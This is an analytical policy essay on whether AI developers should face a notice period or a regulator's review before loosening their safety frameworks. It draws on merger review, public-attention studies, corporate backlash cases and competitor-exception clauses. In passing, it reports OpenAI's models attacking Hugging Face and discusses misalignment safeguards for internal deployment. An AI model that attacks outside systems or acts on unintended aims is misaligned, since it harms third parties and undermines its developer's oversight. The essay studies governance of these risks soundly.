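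To stop a merger, the agency normally has to persuade a federal judge that the deal may substantially lessen competition. Companies that act before the wait ends face fines of up to $53,088 a day. In one recent case, an oil company let its buyer take over much of its daily business before their $1.4 billion deal closed, and the companies involved agreed to pay $5.6 million.

In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 deals and the agencies issued 41 second requests, covering about 2% of the deals eligible for one. The agencies took action against 18 mergers, including two that had not been reported under the Act. They sued over five and settled five others, while companies abandoned four and restructured four. The agencies also ended the wait early for 265 deals.

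The agencies have had less success getting more information at the start. A longer filing form took effect in February 2025, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. An appeals court refused to keep it in force during the FTC's appeal, so companies may use the old form again, as the law firm Katten explains. The appeal was still pending when the FTC released its annual report in summer 2026, and the agency was considering a new rule whatever the outcome. The form matters because officials have only 30 days to decide which deals need a closer look.

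### What happened when smaller mergers became exempt

In 2000, Congress raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million. The change took effect in 2001, according to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*. Smaller mergers were still illegal if they harmed competition, and the agencies could still sue. But the companies no longer had to report these deals or wait.

*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) used the 2001 threshold change to test how much premerger review had achieved. It compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. A general boom or slump in mergers should affect both groups, so a shift in only one suggests that the new threshold caused it. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributed effectively all the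 rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny.

This is good evidence that review had deterred some mergers, which the agencies' own figures can't show because they leave out deals that companies never attempted. The comparison depends on smaller and larger deals otherwise following similar trends. Wollmann's online appendix (2018) partly addresses this by checking whether very large mergers distorted the result.

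Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study did not show whether the additional mergers had harmed anyone. Wollmann's later research partly answers this, finding that exempt mergers of kidney dialysis clinics concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care. It estimated that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have cost $10 million and brought about $2 billion in benefits. Dialysis may be an unusually bad case, though, since patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it.

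An exemption for small loosenings of safety frameworks could have a similar effect. Developers might make more of them, and nobody would be looking.

### Is it the wait or the threat of a lawsuit?

The threat of a lawsuit achieved little when companies did not have to give notice and wait, as was the case before 1976 and for smaller deals after 2001. A wait would also do little to stop a profitable merger if companies knew that nobody would sue. The threat of a lawsuit can even change a deal that a court would allow. The FTC sued to block the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. A judge ruled against the FTC, but the lawsuit had already prompted GTCR to sell part of its own coatings business.

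Wollmann's study can't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of notice, because the exemption removed both. If it had removed only the wait, the agencies would at least have known about small mergers. The wait matters most when a decision is hard to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than a merger, which a court can sometimes undo by splitting up the company, because the weights can't be recalled once they are public.

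A compulsory wait also gives a company a reason to answer questions. In a merger review, the final 30 days do not begin until the companies have supplied what the agency asked for, so withholding documents delays their own deal. An authority investigating after the event lacks this leverage. California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026, four months after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on this allegation, but if it is true, OpenAI could keep training models while the state waited for answers.

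### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, which gave them a say when OpenAI, then controlled by a non-profit, wanted to restructure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, this means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings reviewed the plan for more than a year with outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

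OpenAI first proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. It dropped this idea after pressure from both attorneys general, who could have gone to court, though a public campaign also opposed the plan. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's Office (2025) recorded its terms in a memorandum that OpenAI signed.

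| Change | Notice OpenAI owes California |
|---|---|
| New controlling owner of the company that develops the models | 21 days |
| Change to the company's mission in its charter | 21 days |
| Charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other special rights | 21 days |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days |
| Material change to the authority of the Foundation's safety committee | Advance notice, with no set number of days |
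| Material change to the contract that gives the committee its approval right | A copy, "promptly" |
| Loosening of the Preparedness Framework | None |

Delaware gets the same 21 days' notice, except for a move out of California, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. The Foundation must give each notice before it consents to the change.

During the 21 days, California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and demand any information material to its review. A notice that leaves out required facts does not count as filed, so OpenAI can't let the wait expire while withholding them. But the memorandum does not expressly give the attorney general power to block a change or extend the wait. To stop a change, the state would have to go to court, either under the memorandum or under its general powers over charities. Three weeks is not long to prepare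 such a case, given that the original review took more than a year.

OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's written consent, which is one advantage it has over the developers' own frameworks. But nobody has tested the 21-day rule yet. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had identified no change that had triggered it. A stock market flotation might trigger the rule if it altered the Foundation's special rights.

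Within OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it, so a looser framework would not guarantee a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more information. However, its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The contract that gives it an approval right is unpublished. The attorneys general get advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, which is the closest they come to hearing about a loosening before it happens.

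### What a review of safety frameworks would need

A law would first have to name an authority. State attorneys general and the EU's AI Office already have some of the necessary powers, but developers do not need approval from any of them to change their frameworks.

The authority would also need a legal test, as merger officials have. One option is to ask whether a change would make a catastrophe caused by the developer's own models materially more likely. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its general promise to pause would probably have required a full review under that test. But Anthropic justified the decision partly by pointing to its competitors, and the law would have to specify whether the authority could consider competitors' behavior. If so, officials would have to predict how rival companies would behave, which is much harder than reading one company's test results.

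In court, the government has to prove that a merger is harmful. For a safety framework, it would make more sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the test results and wants the change.

The authority would need few staff. Anthropic published eight versions of its framework between October 2024 and July 2026. If all twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025 revised them that often, the authority would receive about 55 filings a year, compared with about 2,000 for merger officials. Finding people who could judge the filings would be harder, because AI companies compete to hire them. California's right to charge OpenAI's Foundation for outside experts is a useful precedent, although the experts should not depend on AI companies for other work.

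Finally, the review would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the authority misses it. In merger review, the deal can then go ahead, so an overworked agency approves by default. If a loosening needed the authority's approval, a slow authority could block it indefinitely. The merger rule seems better, as long as the clock starts only once the developer has handed over the relevant test results. The old commitment would have to stay in force during the review, and a court would need the power to stop a launch that broke it. Fines alone might not be enough, because at the merger rate they would come to about $19 million a year, which a large developer might decide to pay.

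### Capture, secrecy and slowness

An authority might come to serve the companies it oversees. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, and Fortune (2026) reported that one expert questioned the company's motives. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff that smaller rivals can't. Reviewing only proposals to loosen commitments would help large developers less than requiring a licence to operate, because it would not keep new companies out of the market. But officials could still be lenient with companies they favoured.

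How officials use their discretion can also change with their leadership. Under the same statute, the merger agencies ended the wait early for 1,102 deals in 2016, none in 2023 and 265 in 2025. Giving more than one authority the right to sue offers some protection. For example, four states joined the federal lawsuit against UnitedHealth's purchase of the home-care company Amedisys, and two attorneys general oversee OpenAI.

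Secrecy is a more serious problem. Merger filings are confidential, and the agencies rarely explain why they let a deal through. Akin (2026), a law firm that tracks these investigations, counted only two closing statements in 2025, although the agencies had been opening more than 52 in-depth investigations a year. OpenAI's agreement with California doesn't require anyone to publish the notices either. If a framework review worked like this, the public could lose the chance to object and get no explanation. The law could require the developer to publish the proposed text when it files, and the authority to give reasons for every decision. Only details that would help an attacker would need to stay confidential.

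Developers would probably complain most about the delay. A second request can hold up a merger for many months, and an AI model can be out of date by then. But about 98% of reported mergers never receive one, and a framework authority could similarly approve harmless changes within days. Changes that tighten a rule would not need review. A developer with a sound reason to loosen a rule could also file before it had a model waiting on the change.

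Cases are harder when a developer never files. Merger officials watch the news for unreported deals and hear about others from competitors and customers. Companies also made 31 late filings in fiscal year 2025 for deals they had already completed. A developer that quietly reinterpreted a threshold would leave much less for outsiders to notice, so the authority would depend on employees to report it.

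## Does public scrutiny grow during a notice period, or fade?

General attention to an announcement fades quickly, often within days, but organised opposition can keep growing for months. Which of these matters more depends on who objects. Players and publishers made the owner of Dungeons & Dragons abandon a new licence in 22 days, while OpenAI's opponents needed more than four months to change its restructuring plan. A loosened safety commitment looks more like the OpenAI case, because most of the people it endangers are not customers who could put pressure on the company by cancelling.

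### A model with two curves

Pressure on a company is the harm it expects from going ahead with a change, such as lost customers, resignations or lawsuits. A longer notice period helps opponents if pressure grows during it, and helps the company if pressure fades, because the company can announce a loosening, wait for the criticism to die down and then apply it.

Public attention could fade during a notice period while organised pressure grows. Suppose attention halves every 7 days, so that t days after the announcement it is at 2^(−t/7) of its starting level. Suppose also that opponents need 45 days to read the text, agree on a letter, brief legislators and find a lawyer. If their work builds up evenly, organised pressure after t days is t/45 of its full strength, and stays at full strength from day 45. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

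The total depends on which kind of pressure the company fears more. The last three columns of the table add the two curves together, with the initial burst of attention set at 100%. Across these columns, organised pressure at full strength is treated as half as bad for the company as that burst, equally bad, or twice as bad.

| Notice period | Attention left | Organised pressure | Total if half as costly | Total if equally costly | Total if twice as costly |
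|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% | 31% | 41% | 56% | 87% |
| 30 days | 5% | 67% | 38% | 72% | 138% |
| 90 days | 0.01% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 200% |

If the company fears headlines and lawyers equally, total pressure is lowest on about day 15 and returns to its starting level by day 45. A two-week notice period would end almost exactly when opponents were weakest, and a 90-day period would put no more pressure on the company than a 45-day one. A company that fears headlines twice as much as lawyers can easily wait out the notice period, because the pressure never gets back above half its starting level. So how fast attention fades matters less than whether anyone can organise something the company fears.

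The two curves are probably linked, which makes things harder for opponents. They recruit from people who have noticed the change, and with a 7-day half-life, three quarters of the total attention comes in the first 14 days. If a developer publishes a dense document without a redline and it takes a month for anyone to work out what it means, few people will still be interested, and extending the notice period to 90 days would hardly help. However, a resignation, a lawsuit or the launch of the AI model itself could start a new burst of attention, which the half-life calculation leaves out.

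### How quickly people move on

*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) measured how long topics stay popular. It tracked the 50 most used hashtags hour by hour in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics reached about the same peak but rose and fell faster. Cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments showed a similar acceleration.

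They explain this with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention. A new topic grows because people imitate each other, then people get bored with it, and newer topics take over. In the simplest version there is only one topic, and the audience never forgets what it has already seen. The topic's popularity at time t is then

L(t) = (2K / r_c) × r_p e^(−r_p(t − p)) / (1 + e^(−r_p(t − p)))²

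where p is the time of the peak, r_p is the rate at which people produce content about the topic, r_c is the rate at which they consume it, and K sets the upper limit on attention. Well after the peak the denominator is close to 1, so popularity falls by the same proportion each day. Its half-life is then about 0.69/r_p, which means that if people post twice as fast, they also lose interest twice as fast.

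This supports the shape of the attention curve above but not its 7-day figure. Leading hashtags last for hours, so the general public may lose interest in a changed safety framework well within a week, if it notices the change at all.

Specialists may pay attention for longer. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found almost no acceleration in visits to Wikipedia articles or in citations of scientific papers, and suggest that popularity matters less for sources people use to learn things. This shows only that interest in such sources isn't getting shorter, not that it lasts. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of two long critiques of Anthropic's version 3.0, appeared 36 days after the policy took effect, when only 3% of the attention would have remained in the model.

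Other news can also crowd out a change. ScienceNordic gives an example from December 2018, when Denmark's parliament passed a finance bill that included a controversial centre on the island of Lindholm. The day before, a two-year-old dispute about a song had resurfaced, and Danes argued about that instead. This is an anecdote, but a developer could easily publish a loosening on a busy news day. A notice period would give critics quieter days to object before the change takes effect, which is when they have the best chance.

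### Five changes that became public in advance

In each of these cases, people outside the company learned of a change before it took effect, twice through a leak. The day counts start on the date the change became public.

| Change | Became public | Due to take effect | First concession | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's terms | 4 January 2021 | 8 February 2021 | Day 11 | Postponed, then applied from 15 May |
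| Dungeons & Dragons licence | 5 January 2023, by a leak | 13 January 2023 | Day 8 | Withdrawn on 27 January |
| Unity's runtime fee | 12 September 2023 | 1 January 2024 | Day 10 | Narrowed, then dropped on 12 September 2024 |
| OpenAI's restructuring | 27 December 2024 | No fixed date | Day 129 | Completed in altered form on 28 October 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 16 October 2026, by a leak | No date, as Congress would have to pass it | Day 3 at the latest | Partial revision promised |

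WhatsApp is the clearest example of a company waiting out a protest. It told users to accept new terms on sharing data with its parent company, Facebook, or lose access to the app. Millions installed rival apps, and Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days. WhatsApp delayed the deadline by three months and used the time to explain that the terms mainly concerned messages to businesses and would not let Facebook read private messages, as many users had believed. India's government asked WhatsApp to withdraw the terms, and Hamburg's data protection authority issued an order against Facebook. WhatsApp still went ahead in May with essentially the same text, though it dropped its plan to disable features for people who refused.

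Some of the pressure on WhatsApp therefore faded for a good reason, since the company had answered a mistaken objection. A developer with a sound case for loosening a rule could also use a notice period to answer mistaken objections.

The Dungeons & Dragons protest succeeded completely. Since 2000 the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, had let other companies sell compatible products without paying royalties. A leaked draft would have ended that licence and charged the largest of them 25% of their revenue above $750,000. Tens of thousands of people signed an open letter, subscribers cancelled their accounts on the game's website, and a rival publisher, Paizo, announced its own licence. Wizards dropped the royalties after eight days and published a milder draft on 19 January, with a two-week survey. Of the more than 15,000 people who replied, 88% said they did not want to publish under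 the new licence. Before the survey closed, Wizards gave up, kept the old licence and released the core rules under a Creative Commons licence, which it can't revoke.

Unity, which makes software for building video games, announced a fee of up to $0.20 that studios would pay each time someone installed one of their games, once the game had passed certain thresholds. The fee would have covered games already on sale. Studios threatened to switch to other software, and a group of mobile developers turned off Unity's advertising in their games, which immediately cost Unity money. Ten days after the announcement, Unity limited the fee to games made with a version of its software due the following year and capped it at 2.5% of a game's revenue. Its chief executive left in October. His successor dropped the fee before the new version came out and raised subscription prices instead.

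OpenAI's opponents had less to threaten it with. The company's December 2024 plan would have ended its non-profit parent's control of the business. Elon Musk was already suing the company. In April 2025 more than 50 Californian charities and community groups petitioned the state's attorney general, and twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's case. That month a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

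### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's case is the most recent and the quickest. The company had privately given some congressional offices a draft of a federal AI safety law, and Politico published it on Friday 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and some state AI laws would lapse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Anthropic first responded by defending these provisions as "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

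People who work on AI policy read the text over the weekend and made specific objections, several of which Hashim (2026) collected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out that the draft set no standards for the outside evaluators who would check models, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that a court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. Critics could also compare the draft with a stronger bill already before Congress, the FRONTIER Act.

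By Monday Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, had agreed that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. In the rest of his statement, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm, but he defended the basic procedure for blocking a model and offered only to continue the discussion. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was addressing details and had missed the draft's central problem.

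Critics won this concession unusually easily. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company on the defensive over its reputation for safety, but Anthropic gave up no revenue and delayed no model by promising to rewrite a proposal. It also needed allies to get any bill through Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports only a promise to rewrite part of the bill, which has not yet produced a better one.

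### A protest after the fact

The reaction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework in February 2026 was also loud, but it came after the policy had taken effect. According to Mowshowitz, most of the mainstream press presented the change as Anthropic walking back its core safety promises. The *Wall Street Journal*'s headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". On forums and social media, critics accused the company of breaking a promise that its staff had relied on to defend working there. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had told him the policy bound Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he had never believed in it.

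Anthropic later clarified two passages but restored nothing. Few of these critics had asked it to restore anything, so the lack of notice may not be the reason. Habryka thought the old policy unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, though he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to keep its commitments purely because it had made them. Others supported the change outright, including the AI safety researcher known as davidad, who argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 but no longer did.

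A notice period might have changed what they argued about. Once the policy was in force, the dispute was mostly about trust and broken promises. If it had been a draft, people who accepted that the old rule was unworkable could have proposed a compromise, such as clarifying the old policy's exception for less careful competitors instead of dropping the general promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it inside the company for about a year, while the public had at most a few hours' notice.

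The contrast between version 3.0 and the draft bill doesn't show how much notice matters. The same company responded faster to criticism of the bill, which was not yet final, but it also had less to lose by changing the bill. The political mood had also shifted between the two because, as Hashim notes, a summer of incidents with AI systems had made safety a much more prominent issue.

### The changes nobody remembers

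All five cases are well known because something newsworthy happened in each. Companies constantly announce new terms, and most take effect without outsiders noticing. Suppose companies announce 200 unwelcome changes and reverse 10, and people later remember 8 of the reversals but only 4 of the other 190 changes. Anyone working from memory would conclude that protest succeeds two-thirds of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

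Even loud protests can fail. In 2023 the discussion site Reddit announced that it would start charging the makers of outside apps for access to its data from 1 July. Volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 of its forums for two days in June. Reddit's chief executive told staff that the uproar would pass, as earlier ones had, and it did. The company exempted some apps for disabled users and warned moderators that it could replace them. It brought in the charges on schedule, and several popular apps shut down.

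A fair test would need a list of every announced change, whether or not anyone protested. Nobody keeps one for companies, but US government agencies publish something close to one for their own rules. They must normally publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, and then publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. The law sets no minimum length for the comment period. *How Long Is Long Enough?* (Layne, 2025) says that 30 to 60 days is typical, with more for complex rules.

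Agencies change their proposals a great deal. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 proposed rules from 2016 to 2026 with their final versions, sentence by sentence. Only 32% of the obligations survived in recognisable form. This doesn't show that comments caused the changes, because agencies also reconsider proposals on their own. Some obligations may also have survived in completely different words, so the true share could be higher.

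*Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019) summarises a study of whether changes to 21 rules proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency matched what commenters requested. The study compared 417 comments from companies and organisations with 720 mass campaigns, in which supporters send near-identical letters. The requested changes matched the actual ones 42% of the time for the organisations' own comments and 26% of the time for the campaigns. Organisations tended to send technical or legal arguments, while campaign letters averaged 223 words and mostly expressed a view. Some matches must be coincidences, since the agency might have made the same changes anyway.

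Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* objects to comparing letters with legal arguments, because the same groups often organise both. It looked at whole coalitions instead, and found little evidence that public campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. Campaigns did bring in members of Congress, and coalitions with more legislators on their side did better, but legislators sided more often with business. Varied allies may also help. Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) studied nearly 350 rules and found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation.

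A comment's effect also depends on what it asks for. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies changed their text more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, but much less often when it asked for a different policy. The same was true of readers' requests to Anthropic about version 3.0.

These studies suggest that pressure that builds slowly is more useful. A thousand angry messages can arrive on the first day, but a technical argument or a broad coalition takes weeks. Layne argues that short comment periods can make a decision look already made, and that they hurt small groups most because those groups have no staff ready to write a response. The people who set the timetable may understand this. According to the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, the political scientist Rachel Potter found that agencies planned shorter rulemaking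 periods when they faced pressure from interest groups. A developer free to choose its own notice period could likewise shorten it for its least popular changes.

Agencies have to consider relevant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't, whereas an AI developer can ignore the comments it receives. Public comments might therefore achieve less at a company than at an agency, unless something else gives the company a reason to read them. But the studies compare drafts with final texts, so they would miss any effect that notice had before the draft was published. A developer that knew experts would have two months to criticize its text might never propose the worst version.

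### What made companies give way

Companies made large concessions when they still needed something from the people objecting, or from someone they could persuade. Wizards needed other publishers and paying subscribers, and Unity needed studios to keep showing its advertisements. OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to sue. Reddit needed moderators but could replace them. WhatsApp needed its users, but most stayed because leaving on their own would have made it harder to reach friends and family on the app.

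The customers who won also knew what the change would cost them. On the day of the announcement, a studio could multiply $0.20 by its number of installations, so it didn't need an expert or a campaign to explain the problem. That is why these protests took days instead of the 45 days in the model. But someone reading a new threshold for biological weapons can't calculate their own share of the risk, and would need an expert to explain whether it had gone up.

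Some of the texts were still drafts, which probably also helped. Wizards could present its retreat as the result of consulting its players, and Anthropic could call its bill a starting point for discussion. A company that has adopted and defended a policy has to admit a mistake to reverse it. Unity reversed such a policy, but it apologized publicly and its chief executive left within weeks.

A developer that loosens its safety framework needs much less from the public. Its staff could resist the change, but most customers have little reason to, and the people most worried about it are often researchers and campaigners who buy little from the company. They can supply good arguments within a few weeks, which may be enough to get careless wording corrected or to embarrass a company that markets itself on safety. But they would probably have to persuade a legislator, a regulator or a court to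 stop a loosening that the company badly wants.

Public scrutiny takes longer to build than most proposed notice periods last. If OpenAI had been free to restructure 90 days after announcing its plan, it could have done so on 27 March 2025, before the charities' petition, the former employees' brief and the letter to the attorneys general in April. Those efforts still mattered because OpenAI could not safely proceed until both attorneys general had finished their reviews.

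## How do emergency and competitor exceptions get round a delay?

Exceptions get round a delay most easily when the people who want to skip it also decide whether the exception applies. US agencies decide for themselves what counts as an emergency, and between 2003 and 2010 they published no draft for about a third of their major rules. AI developers would similarly decide for themselves whether a rival's behaviour allows them to relax their safeguards. They can also avoid a delay without using an exception, by announcing that readers had misunderstood the rule.

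### Exceptions in Finland, Belgium and the United States

Finland normally amends its constitution by a simple majority before an election and a two-thirds majority after it. But if five sixths of the members voting declare an amendment urgent, the sitting parliament can pass it by a two-thirds majority without waiting for an election. Parliament did this in 2018 to weaken the protection of private communications, because the government wanted to pass new intelligence laws before the 2019 election.

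The same procedure lets parliament pass a law that conflicts with the constitution without amending it. In July 2024 parliament passed a temporary law this way, letting border guards turn away asylum seekers when a foreign state uses migrants to pressure Finland. The vote was 167 to 31. The five-sixths threshold was 165, so three members could have stopped the law by changing sides. It was due to lapse after a year, but parliament extended it to the end of 2026.

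A five-sixths rule gives the opposition a veto, but it doesn't keep exceptions rare if the main parties agree. In the twentieth century, Finnish parliaments passed hundreds of laws that departed from the constitution, before the constitution of 2000 allowed only limited departures. In Sweden, where five sixths of a committee can waive the nine-month requirement, members have done so only twice.

Belgium had no urgent procedure for amending its constitution, so in 2012 its parliament created a temporary one. Normally, parliament must first list the articles that may change. Both chambers then dissolve, and the newly elected ones can amend those articles by a two-thirds vote. After the 2010 election, eight parties took more than a year to agree on a reform of the state that affected unlisted articles. The amendment rule itself was listed, so parliament added a clause to it that let the current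 chambers amend specified provisions without another election.

Opponents objected that this denied voters their say. The clause did little lasting damage to the rule because it named the provisions it covered, kept the two-thirds majority and applied only to the parliament elected in 2010. But any later parliament could do the same if its predecessor had listed the amendment rule.

US agencies use their exception far more often. They can skip the usual proposal and comment period for "good cause", for example when notice would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies published no proposal for about 35% of the major rules they issued from 2003 to 2010. In its sample, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules issued without a proposal, or roughly 27% of all major rules.

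Some of these rules left little to discuss, because Congress had already dictated their content. But the agency decides for itself whether it has good cause, and a court checks only if somebody sues. Employers who cite the WARN Act's exceptions are in much the same position. Agencies can also use the good-cause exception to loosen rules faster. In April 2025 President Trump told them to use it, where the law allowed, to repeal regulations they considered unlawful.

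The Swedish and Finnish governments can skip the wait only if some of their opponents vote for it, whereas an agency only has to give its own reasons. An AI developer's management would be in a similar position to the agency, but with less reason to fear a court challenge.

### What the developers' competitor clauses allow

A competitor-parity clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit one. It applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if:

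- it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Under these conditions, OpenAI could not act on mere suspicion about a rival or adjust its safeguards secretly. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, it could acknowledge the adjustment on the day it made the change, and the clause sets no date for restoring the old safeguards.

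The first condition also becomes easier to meet as more companies relax. Suppose a rival's model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%. Another company might calculate that weakening its own safeguards would add half a percentage point, and decide that this is too little to matter. If six companies reasoned this way, together they would add three points. The third condition would keep each of them slightly safer than the rival, so the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone.

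Anthropic also worries about careless rivals setting the pace, but it makes certain promises only when its rivals are careful or far behind, rather than promising safeguards and excusing itself when rivals are careless. Appendix A of its policy sets out three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
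|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
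| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place if it can't tell how careful a rival is, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay in that situation and admits that in many cases it will not have enough information. One careless competitor close behind is enough to cancel both promises to delay. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it would not be obliged to.

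Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer than either. It said the company's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but not how many would have to or how the company would judge this. Meta's framework of the same month built the comparison with other developers into its thresholds. A model reached the strictest threshold only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so if a rival's model already enabled the same catastrophe, Meta's could arguably stay below the threshold without Meta having to invoke an exception.

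OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal-compliance document, has no competitor clause, so a rival's carelessness would not excuse a breach. But the framework's promises are less specific. For instance, it commits OpenAI to keeping risks at "acceptable levels", and OpenAI could take a rival's model into account when deciding what is acceptable.

### How often would a competitor exception be open?

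None of the four companies has a delay rule, so these clauses are not exceptions to one. But a developer that accepted a notice period would probably ask for a similar clause, such as one letting it loosen a rule immediately when a competitor releases a powerful model.

That exception would be open most of the time. In the 90 days to 19 February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone made nine major releases. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2-Codex came out in November and December. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed between 5 and 19 February. A fourth developer allowed to skip its notice period for 30 days after each release could have done so on 71 of the 90 days. If the exception had lasted 60 days, it would never have closed, because the longest gap between releases was 49 days.

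A stricter trigger would allow the exception less often. OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival lacks comparable safeguards, and the companies behind these nine releases all had some safeguards. But once a stricter trigger was met, it might stay met indefinitely. A dangerous model stays dangerous after the week of its release, so a single one could justify skipping every later notice period in the same area of risk.

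### Reinterpreting the text

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as reaching its High threshold for cybersecurity. At that threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A model is misaligned when it acts on aims its developer did not intend.

OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the report its framework requires on such safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack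 over a long period without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company was confident it had complied and called the group's reading wrong. The framework gives OpenAI some support. Next to the list of requirements, it describes the risks they address, and the only risk involving a misaligned model arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, so it would make sense for the safeguard to depend on the same condition.

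But the requirement itself contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording clear. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The critics' reading fits the wording better, though OpenAI's account of what it intended is plausible.

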